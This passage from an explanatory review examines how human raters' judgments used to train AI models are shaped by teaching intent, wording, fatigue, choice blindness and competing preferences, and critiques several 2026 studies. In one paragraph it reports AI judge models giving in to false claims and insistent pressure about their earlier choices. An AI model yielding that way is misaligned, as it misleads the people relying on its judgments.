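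Sun and colleagues' trained participants learned to teach robots more effectively by making each movement in much the same way. Ho and colleagues' participants had done almost the opposite on the coloured tiles, wandering and doubling back to make the rewards obvious. A swerve that helps an observer infer a goal could make a robot that simply copies it perform worse. Consistent demonstrations could still include more than one solution. When the task allowed a route on either side of an obstacle and participants demonstrated both, the robots used both, and those that learned from trained participants still succeeded about twice as often.

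People might also learn to teach from the robot itself. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) studies how people's teaching changes when a robot guides them. In one phase without guidance, participants chose the starting positions of a cube and a gripper, then gave the ten demonstrations they believed would help the robot most.

It is less clear how far this applies to language models, where the person usually compares two answers and has few ways to be expressive. Raters who choose more consistently than usual to make the lesson clear will overstate their preference, just like those who exaggerate to get their way. The standard choice model is a literal learner, so if raters pick a plain answer over a flattering one 95% of the time instead of 70%, it infers a reward gap of 2.9 instead of 0.85. The trained model might then give up too much warmth to avoid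 flattery. Engineers could correct for this if they knew which raters were teaching, but about three in ten people Ho and colleagues asked to teach behaved more as if they were just doing the task.

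## How stable are raters' judgments across wording, order and occasion?

People don't always answer the same question in the same way, which makes the awareness effect harder to measure. In one public dataset, a single rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

How much this matters depends on whether the changes are random error or systematic distortion, as when a certain wording makes most raters stricter.

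### Asking the same people again

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called that answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", although chance could explain this difference.

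A rate of 68% sounds poor, but the standard choice model predicts plenty of switching. Suppose someone has a stable preference for answer A and picks it 80% of the time. The probability that they make the same choice on two occasions is

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

The retest results are therefore consistent with people having steady preferences and making random errors. By the same calculation, "slightly better" corresponds to a preference of about 71 to 29, and "much better" to one of about 85 to 15. These figures are rough because participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change.

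People are steadier on some other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order after a long delay, no rating moved by more than one point. But similarity is a more factual question than preference, and one point is a quarter of the scale's range.

### Conflicting scores in two datasets

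Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two datasets that other researchers had collected. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and scored the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100.

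Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as conflicting if its scores differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). They argue that a few bad raters can't explain this, because the median rater gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

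The conflict rate in PRISM depends heavily on which pairs are included. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs contained conflicts.

Many of these conflicts may also be sensible judgments. In PRISM, 65 of the 136 conflicts involved the same answer. In the other 71, the rater had scored two different answers, and one may have been better. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues themselves considered one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs they found. Judging by their appendix, the rater had given the more harmful prompt the higher score in about 106 of the 240 conflicts.

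### Four types of response

Scores can change for several reasons, so Ghafouri and colleagues divide responses into four types and suggest ways to tell them apart.

| Type of response | Where the answer comes from | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no opinion but answers anyway | Ask the same question on another occasion |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference while answering, from whatever stands out | Ask the same question in different words |
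| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the task, loses track of the scale or takes a short cut | Reverse the order of the options, or look for high scores given to obvious failures |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may be weak | See whether the answer survives the other checks, fits related views and predicts behaviour |

The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea of a *non-attitude*. In 1964, he reported that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their answers months earlier. People may answer such questions to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option can dramatically change the distribution of answers, but most rating tasks do not offer it.

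The checks overlap, since both a non-attitude and a constructed preference could change over a few days. They also miss raters who consistently answer a different question from the one the designer intended. For example, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass every repeat test. To detect this, researchers would need to interview raters about how they understand the question, or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

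### The greeting and other exact repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues then selected the PRISM conflicts in which one person had given different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. They found 44, with an average gap of 35 points between the scores. They classified 25 as non-attitudes (57%), 14 as constructed preferences (32%), four as measurement artefacts (9%) and one as a genuine but unsettled preference (2%).

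The "Hello" scores are their clearest example of a non-attitude. They also put in this group an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure-hunting game), which the same rater scored 89 and 15. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54. They call this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. In one of the measurement artefacts, the AI only repeated the user's message, and the rater scored this 91 and 50.

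The 57% covers only these 44 conflicts, which the researchers chose because the scores disagreed, so it can't show how often raters have no opinion. For that, we would also need to count the exact repeats in which the scores agreed. A few people could also strongly influence such a small sample, since the three scores for "Hello" alone make three conflicting pairs.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified each case partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, and they classified all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. This pattern largely follows from how they defined their categories, although they treat it as evidence that the categories are meaningful.

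Scores can change for more ordinary reasons. PRISM participants saw up to four replies to their opening message, and a plain "Hi there!" may seem fine beside three similar greetings but dull beside a warmer one. The slider showed no numbers, so participants couldn't deliberately repeat an earlier score. Later in each conversation, they saw two replies from the same model at once. Some of the exact repeats may therefore have been identical replies shown together, leaving the rater no time to change their mind.

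### Two wordings of the same request

To test whether wording affected scores, Ghafouri and colleagues used the three pairs of PluriHarms requests that they considered equivalent. Among 281 pairs of scores, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

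| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

Large differences were about equally common in the first two pairs, but they affected the averages differently. For the app, some raters were stricter about the first wording and others about the second, so the averages almost matched. For the reactor, the first wording scored 15 points higher on average, and adding more raters wouldn't remove that difference.

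The two reactor prompts may not be equivalent. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and allowed up to two versions into the final dataset. Two similar prompts may therefore differ because one was written to be more harmful. Also, the aim in the first reactor prompt is to increase reactivity rapidly, which sounds more like sabotage than the second prompt's aim of maximising power output. This could explain a moderate difference in scores, but hardly a drop from 100 to 0.

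In the four pairs that were not equivalent, 7.9% of responses rated the milder prompt as worse by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such reversals as non-attitudes, although moving the slider carelessly would produce the same result. A single researcher decided which prompt in each pair was worse, and seven pairs are too few to show how common wording effects are.

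### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent raters judged content as less harmful. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave scores 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Across raters, inconsistency and average harm score had a correlation of −0.65. If they are right, inconsistency would distort the average harm score as well as making it noisier.

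This result uses a different measure from the counts of conflicting pairs. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected for a random set of prompts rated by the same person. A ratio near 1 means that scores within a theme vary as much as scores for a random set, which they treat as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

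A careful rater can get a ratio near 1. Suppose one theme contains five prompts of increasing severity. One rater scores them 85, 90, 90, 95 and 100, and another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The variances are 26 and 800. If each rater's scores for a random set of five prompts also have a variance of 800, their ratios are 0.03 and 1. The second rater counts as inconsistent even though they put the prompts in the right order and might give the same scores tomorrow.

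The second rater also has a lower average, so the measure could create a link between leniency and "inconsistency" when raters disagree about how harmful the milder requests are. This is a serious alternative explanation because the PluriHarms prompts deliberately cover a range of severity.

The paper's abstract overstates the effect of removing the less consistent raters. It gives 13 points as the change in average scores after filtering, but in the results section that figure is the difference between the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing the lower one raises the overall average by only half the difference, about 6.6 points.

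The abstract also states that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but this figure appears to add together two results, only one of which involves removing inconsistent raters. The researchers repeatedly sampled five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. According to the appendix, sampling only from the more consistent half of raters changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and sampling only from the less consistent half changed 11. Adding the two gives 28 of 150, which matches the abstract's figure.

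Li and colleagues chose many borderline prompts for the dataset, so removing any group of raters might change some verdicts. To isolate the effect of inconsistency, we would need to know how many verdicts change after removing a random half of the raters.

### Inattention and richer noise models

Some raters may not have been paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that conflicts remain among people who pass attention checks and score clear-cut items consistently, and that conflicts vary with wording and type of content. But an attention check mainly catches people who ignore the whole task. It may miss someone who reads most answers carefully but skims an occasional greeting, and people are probably more likely to skim a greeting than a discussion of abortion.

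Engineers can already build choice models that give each rater a separate reliability, or each question a separate difficulty. Others who accept that the inconsistency is real may think a better choice model can account for it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this approach loses the important distinction between non-attitudes, which contain no information about what the rater values, and constructed preferences, which contain some information about how the rater judges one particular wording. They add that ordinary noise models are badly suited to errors that make scores more lenient.

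That second point is weaker if their measure of inconsistency counts careful distinctions as unstable judgment. The first is more convincing. An engineer could add a term for the wording of a question, but can't estimate it from data in which each person sees one wording once. In most large preference datasets, raters rarely judge the same answer twice, which is why Ghafouri and colleagues had so few exact repeats to study.

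The researchers accept that they have not shown how common these problems are in commercial training data or how much they affect the finished model.

### Order, scales and instructions

The order of two answers seems to have a small effect on human raters. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters favoured the second answer by 5.1%. They may have been more impressed by what they read last, but stronger models may also have written more of the second answers. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, repeated 10% of the comparisons with the answers swapped. People gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average.

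Designers can also make order effects less harmful by randomising which answer comes first. Raters may still favour the second position, but each kind of answer will appear there about half the time. The bias then adds random error instead of systematically favouring, say, longer answers.

The choice of scale may matter more. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for answers shown singly and in pairs. The two methods gave inconsistent results in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper suggests that people notice different qualities when they can compare answers. A short answer might seem complete until the rater sees one that also covers an important exception.

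*HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a more reassuring result, a correlation of 0.90 between raters' preferences and the difference in helpfulness scores. Raters still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal scores. They had not necessarily changed their minds, because two answers can both deserve 4 out of 5 even if one is slightly better.

Rewording the instructions can also change raters' judgments. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an earlier study in which paraphrasing the guidelines reduced agreement between raters from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, although the raters confirmed that the task was the same. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The paper's own study of ten raters found a similar difference of 0.07. Lower agreement shows that the wording affected some judgments, but not whether it made raters more favourable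 to a particular kind of answer.

### Explaining a choice they didn't make

In a choice-blindness experiment, researchers secretly replace what a person chose with the option they rejected, then ask them to explain their choice. The first such study, published in 2005, used photographs of faces, and participants noticed only 13% of the swaps when they happened.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people rating AI answers would report that their choices had been swapped. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. After some choices, a new page showed the answer they had supposedly selected and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had not chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

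One participant chose an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. On the next page, the participant praised an answer as "specific and accurate" even though it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

The 91% is not an error rate for training data, because in ordinary rating work nobody swaps the answers and the platform stores the choice the rater made. Failing to notice a swap also doesn't show that the original choice was wrong. Raters may choose between two unfamiliar texts for a good reason and forget a moment later which one they picked. They may also assume they clicked the wrong button, or trust the page more than their memory.

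The explanations suggest that many people kept their original reasons after the swap. Wu found that 34.5% of explanations matched the answer the participant had chosen rather than the one shown on the screen. Another 21% matched the answer shown, 35.5% were too vague to assign to either, and in the remaining 9% the participant reported the swap. Nine participants reported no swaps during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. AI models initially coded the explanations, and only an explicit objection counted as noticing.

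The experiment is more worrying for companies that collect written reasons along with choices. If people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, their explanations of real choices may be unreliable too. To test whether the choices themselves are stable, researchers would need to ask participants to judge the same pairs again. Wu lists this as future work.

Wu also tested 15 AI models as judges. After each model picked one of two answers, the experimenter calmly told it that it had picked the other. Nine models accepted the false claim no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable with those for people, because the models could still read both answers and their earlier choice, while the human participants could not.

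In a further test, the models first gave their choice without reasons. This made four of them significantly more likely to accept the false statement, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected nearly all the false statements. Direct pressure had a much broader effect. When the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but insisted that the other answer was much better, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. The models tested, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were not among the strongest of late 2026, so current judges may behave differently.

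Finally, Wu trained reward models on data in which he had randomly reversed some of the labels. These reversals did not come from the experiment with people. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers for a small model, while halving it for a larger model took 32.6%. Accuracy is less sensitive to such errors, because a model can still rank two answers correctly when the gap between them shrinks. With 10% of labels reversed, the small model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points.

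Reversing the labels on close comparisons did more damage than reversing them on clear ones. Wu also used the small reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. With half the labels reversed, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, although the reward model's scores for them kept rising as the number of answers increased. Reversing a random 50% of labels removes all information from them, so this result shows the extreme case and doesn't measure how bad real data are.

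### Fatigue, pay and strain

Raters may also change as they work. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the early batches to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the late ones, with a clear upward trend for two of the three raters. Agreement between raters also fell most steeply in those late batches. This looks like fatigue, but the study had only three raters, and they were labelling sentiment rather than choosing between AI answers.

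There is even less evidence about how pay affects raters' judgments. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) considers how companies could monitor raters and reward careful work, but does not establish how pay changes the preferences raters record. Raters might think longer when paid by the hour and hurry when paid by the item. A fair test would randomly assign them to different forms of pay and give them the same comparisons.

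In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that prolonged stress at work could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, toward AI answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional reassurance. They include a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data on raters. Their evidence of stressful conditions comes mainly from content moderation, where workers repeatedly see violent and abusive material.

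The authors illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers. If strain affects 20% of judgments and makes a reassuring answer 15 percentage points more likely to win, its overall share rises by 3 points:

0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03

An even split would become 53 to 47, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12 under the standard choice model. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions would not remove this gap. Shared conditions also make the data less informative than data from the same number of independent raters. In another example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1. For estimating an average, these raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

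Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. One is that raters will increasingly favour reassuring answers as they see more distressing material. Only companies with records of individual raters could test this. Others concern the finished models, such as that unusually strong reassurance will appear mainly in conversations about trauma or loneliness rather than neutral ones. Evidence from finished models would be indirect, because a company might have asked its raters to reward sympathy in those conversations.

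Even a clear change in raters' judgments over time would be hard to interpret. Raters who come to prefer reassuring replies after reading hundreds of messages from people in distress may be under strain, or they may have learned what such people find helpful. To help distinguish these explanations, a company could randomly vary how much distressing material raters see before they all judge the same set of comparisons, then repeat those comparisons after a rest. If the preference for reassurance disappeared after the rest, strain would be the more likely explanation.

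## Is there a baseline preference to recover?

If a rater judged differently after a rest, someone would still have to decide whether an AI should learn from the tired judgments or the rested ones. Economists and psychologists disagree about whether such questions have a right answer. Some believe people have stable preferences but make mistakes when acting on them. Others believe people form many preferences only when asked, so in those cases there is no earlier preference to recover. People may also have several real preferences, such as an impulsive one and a considered one, in which case whoever uses the data has to choose between them.

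### A stable preference beneath the errors

Economists call the tastes that would explain a person's choices *revealed preferences*. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) contrast these with normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They see no reason to separate the two when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but they do when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares. Workers on average believe that such shares are less risky than a diversified fund, so her choice partly reveals confusion about risk.

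Pension enrolment shows how much behaviour can change while people's interests stay the same. At four American companies, between 25% and 43% of employees had joined the savings plan six months after being hired if they had to sign up themselves. When the companies enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. The employees' need for a pension probably didn't depend on how they were enrolled. Another company required new employees to choose whether to join, and its enrolment rate was between those for the two defaults. Beshears and colleagues suggest that such active decisions may be closer to what people really want.

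Beshears and colleagues warn that choices are an especially poor guide to what people want when people choose passively, face complicated options, have little experience, respond to marketing, or must weigh the present against the future. At least two of these conditions apply to rating AI answers. Long answers about tax, for example, are complicated, and raters rarely find out whether the advice they preferred would have worked. Credit card customers do get feedback on their choices, because they are charged fees for their mistakes. New customers pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes a customer a third less likely to pay it again the next month. Beshears and colleagues would therefore give extra weight to the choices of experienced and well-informed people, and also consider what people say they want.

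### Preferences formed by the question

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews evidence that people often construct a preference while answering, rather than having one waiting to be measured. One of his main examples is an experiment from 1973 on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers considered two bets. The safer bet gave them an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave them a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. On average, both bets are worth the same number of chips:

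Safer bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9

Long shot: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9

Gamblers chose the safer bet and the long shot about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they asked more for the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

People seem to set a price by starting from the amount they could win and not lowering it enough. When they choose, they focus more on the chances of winning. In a later study, replacing the money with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners reduced these reversals from 41% to 24%, which fits this explanation.

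The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make the reversals disappear by designing experiments that addressed thirteen possible objections to earlier studies. The reversals persisted, but other researchers eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

The market results fit both views. Practice may have helped people discover what they already wanted, or it may have taught them to construct consistent answers. To find out, researchers could have one group start by choosing between bets and another start by pricing them, then see whether practice leads both groups to value the bets the same way. If each group stayed close to its starting point, construction would be the better explanation.

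Slovic applies the idea to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, homes and medical treatments. The idea would be much less plausible for a liking for tea. He quotes a recommendation that survey designers work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". Designers of AI rating tasks could do this by helping raters think through the relevant considerations before they choose. The designers would then share responsibility for the answers, much like a doctor whose explanation shapes a patient's decision about treatment.

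A baseline preference can still exist if people construct their preferences on the spot, because there is still a fact about what a rater would choose in a particular task if the choice weren't training an AI. But the same rater might have one baseline when comparing two answers and another when scoring them separately, so researchers who measure the awareness effect in one format can't assume it is the same in the other.

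### More than one real preference

Even a person with stable preferences may have more than one set. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, but the guest may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

They model an online service in the same way. A user's considered self enjoys items until it has had enough. The impulsive self may then keep the user watching, which takes time from other things they could be doing. In one invented case, each item is worth 3 points until the user has had enough and nothing after that, while the time spent on each item would be worth 1 point if used for something else. If the user wants five items and stops there, the visit is worth 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 points.

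The service then changes its recommendations, and the average visit grows to nine items. If the user now wants all nine, the visit is worth 9 × 2 = 18 points. If they still want only five and can't stop, the extra four items subtract 4 points, and the visit is worth 10 − 4 = 6 points. The service records nine items in both cases, so visit length alone can't show whether the change helped.

If the service makes its content even harder to put down, visits can grow to an average of 15 items. The ten unwanted items then cancel out the benefit of the first five. Beyond that point, the model predicts the user will abruptly stop visiting, even though their activity was rising until then.

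Plans and actions can also conflict. Beshears and colleagues describe someone who counts everything in the future at half its value. Suppose an evening of piano practice takes 4 points of effort and brings this person 6 points of satisfaction the next day. When they plan it a week ahead, they halve both amounts, and the practice looks worthwhile (3 − 2 = 1). On the evening itself, they count the effort in full and halve only the satisfaction, so they would rather not practise (3 − 4 = −1). An AI that learned from the plan would encourage practice, but one that learned from the evening's behaviour would suggest skipping it.

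Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Many people would agree, but data on behaviour can't show that they're right. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue for taking account of *meta-preferences*, or preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to be rid of a prejudice. Meta-preferences could justify siding with the considered self, but some people feel that their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

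### Which choice is the mistake?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise attempts to work out what people would choose if they didn't make mistakes. They discuss an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money, while others received the mug first and could then sell it back. Choosers valued the mug at a median of $3.12 and sellers at $7.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, so it is hard to see a good reason for the difference. But nothing in the experiment shows whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 too high.

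In another of their examples, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch. Hunger at the time of choosing seems irrelevant to what they should eat the following week, but it doesn't follow that the healthy snack is the right choice.

Infante and colleagues argue that correcting such choices assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this agent would form its preferences. Defenders of the approach usually reply that they don't assume such an agent, but they would still need a way to decide which price for the mug is correct.

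Some mistakes are much clearer. Infante and colleagues accept that a household is probably making one when it pays more than necessary for exactly the same energy. Rating tasks include both clear mistakes and choices that may not be mistakes at all. A designer can safely say a rater is mistaken to prefer the wrong solution to an equation, but if the rater chooses a brisk reply for a bereaved person over a gentle one, a designer who "corrects" that choice may only be replacing the rater's taste with their own.

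### One choice, two explanations

Even if everyone has a single true preference, behaviour alone can't reveal it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) illustrates this with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only if he holds two particular cards. This is unlikely, but he has been playing confidently. Alice could fold and lose, but she calls, so they compare hands.

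Alice's call has two possible explanations. She may want to win money and have chosen well, because her hand is probably better. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, but have chosen badly, because she took his confidence as proof of a winning hand and ignored the odds.

Watching more hands would help an ordinary observer, but only because the observer already makes assumptions about people. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without such assumptions, even perfect knowledge of what Alice would do in every situation isn't enough to determine what she wants. They divide behaviour into a reward function, which describes what a person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The simplest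 such planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

The standard choice model has a similar problem. When 70 out of 100 raters pick answer A over answer B, the data determine only that the rationality parameter b multiplied by the reward gap is 0.85. Two of the possible explanations are:

b = 1 and rA − rB = 0.85

b = −1 and rA − rB = −0.85

In the second case, raters value B more but tend to pick the answer they value less. If the engineers reverse the sign of every reward and assume raters choose this way, the model makes the same predictions for every pair of answers.

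This explanation seems absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits doesn't rule it out, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds only a few symbols to the program. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as that people want nothing and just behave as they do, or that they want to perform exactly the actions they perform.

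A believable explanation would probably need a longer program, because it would have to specify the strength of every human bias. In one study, for example, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a believable explanation. Their simplicity result depends on using a reasonable programming language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign take little code.

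### Assumptions that would break the tie

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern what counts as a sensible desire or a mistake.

One such assumption is that people usually choose what they value more. In the standard choice model, this means that b is positive, which rules out the reversed explanation, but engineers still have to choose how large b is. The assumption can also be false. For example, most people get the Linda puzzle wrong, and engineers who assumed these people were choosing well would conclude that they wanted the wrong answer.

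A designer could also assume that people choose well in certain situations. If Alice had seen Bob's cards, her decision to call or fold would show whether she wanted to win. To apply this to the original hand, the designer would have to assume that she wanted the same thing when the cards were hidden.

Designers can also decide in advance that some influences are not reasons to prefer an answer. Few people think an answer is better because it appears on the left, so if swapping the positions changes a rater's choice, designers can treat that as an error. But as with the two prices for the mug, knowing that there was an error may not show which choice was right.

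Armstrong and Mindermann also consider inferring what Alice wants from how she reaches her decision. If she calculates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she probably wants money. If she judges Bob's chances from his behaviour and calls when she expects to lose, she probably wants him to win. To do this with a real person, researchers would need to know what the relevant brain activity represents.

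Researchers can measure the awareness effect without any of these assumptions about what people value. Treiman and colleagues only had to compare how often two groups refused low offers. Researchers need such assumptions to claim that the trainers revealed a real concern for fairness, or that they were only showing off.

### Comparing what people say with what they choose

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people convey their preferences to an AI better through instructions or through examples. Their analysis covers 267 US adults, who each made 13 choices between lotteries, knowing that an AI would use these choices to decide on their behalf. They then wrote instructions for the AI. Finally, they made 13 similar choices without knowing that the researchers would use these to test the AI's predictions.

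The researchers gave either the earlier choices or the written instructions to Claude Opus 4.5, which predicted the final 13 choices.

| What the AI received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| An AI-written description of those choices | 73% |

The difference between choices and instructions was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small, about 0.4 choices out of 13. Two earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the more informative types of question. The success of the AI-written descriptions suggests that words can convey these preferences well, but that many people struggle to find the right ones.

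People were also poor judges of which method was more accurate for them. They could have the AI act for them based on either their choices or their instructions. Among those for whom one method was more accurate, 56% picked that method, which is not significantly more than half.

The experiment favours choices over written instructions, because the researchers measured success by how well the AI predicted further choices. If someone wrote "avoid unnecessary risks" but repeatedly took a gamble, an AI that followed the instruction would score badly, even if the person would regret the gambles. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when people's stated preferences differ from those their choices show, it may be unclear which are the true ones. When the models received both the choices and the instructions, and these pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time,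 compared with 49% for GPT-5.4.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people say they value in AI answers with the ratings they give. It reanalyses the PRISM data, in which 1,396 people said how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models.

Ratings depended strongly on things the survey hadn't asked about. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, after the researchers controlled for its other measured features. This is a practical case of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The ratings could come from people who want long answers and recognise them, or from people who want accurate answers and mistake length for accuracy. People tended to see longer answers as more factual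 and informative. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to check the answers' accuracy independently.

At first, people's stated priorities seemed almost unrelated to their ratings. Chen and colleagues represented each quality with simple text features, such as the number of figures and names for factual accuracy. When people rated a quality one standard deviation more important, they gave only 0.09 more points for each standard deviation of the matching feature (p = 0.30).

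The researchers then measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer. The corresponding figure rose to 0.85 points (p < 0.001). People who said they cared about accuracy favoured models that others found accurate, but not answers with more figures and names. Much of the apparent conflict between what people said and what they chose may therefore have come from a poor measure of what they meant. This comparison was exploratory, and people's perceptions of the 21 models' different qualities were closely related, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

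Specific requests were more informative about how people judged length. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less credit for length, and those who had asked for longer answers gave more. This was true even when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. However, their method detected only about a fifth of such requests.

Chen and colleagues also found evidence of stable differences between people. On a standardised scale, the average weight people gave to length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven would prefer shorter answers, other things being equal.

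But those people were hard to identify. Most participants had only about six conversations, and estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations had a correlation of 0.02. Predictions of which answer someone would prefer were 65.8% accurate. Personal information improved that accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model improved it by 1.11 points. So a stable preference can exist even when the data are too limited to recover it for each person.

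The results also support the view that preferences depend on the situation. People gave more credit for length when they discussed controversial topics, for example. The ratings alone don't show whether they had a stable preference for thoroughness on difficult questions or decided what they wanted as each conversation developed.

### Is the baseline the right target?

Even a perfectly measured baseline might be the wrong thing to teach an AI. In Treiman's example, a self-driving car trained by unusually careful drivers may stop at yellow lights where other drivers expect it to continue, which could be dangerous. In the newspaper report that GovTech reprinted, she concludes that the "AI might need to learn to run yellows" if most people do.

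Whether she is right depends on how many drivers expect the car ahead to continue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that continuing through a short yellow light carries a 2 in a million risk of a collision. Stopping is safe if the driver behind expects it, but carries a 10 in a million risk if that driver expects the car to continue. The average risk of stopping is then 0.5 in a million if 5% of drivers expect the car to continue, and 5 in a million if 50% do. The two options are equally risky at 20%, so stopping is safer below that share and continuing is safer above it.

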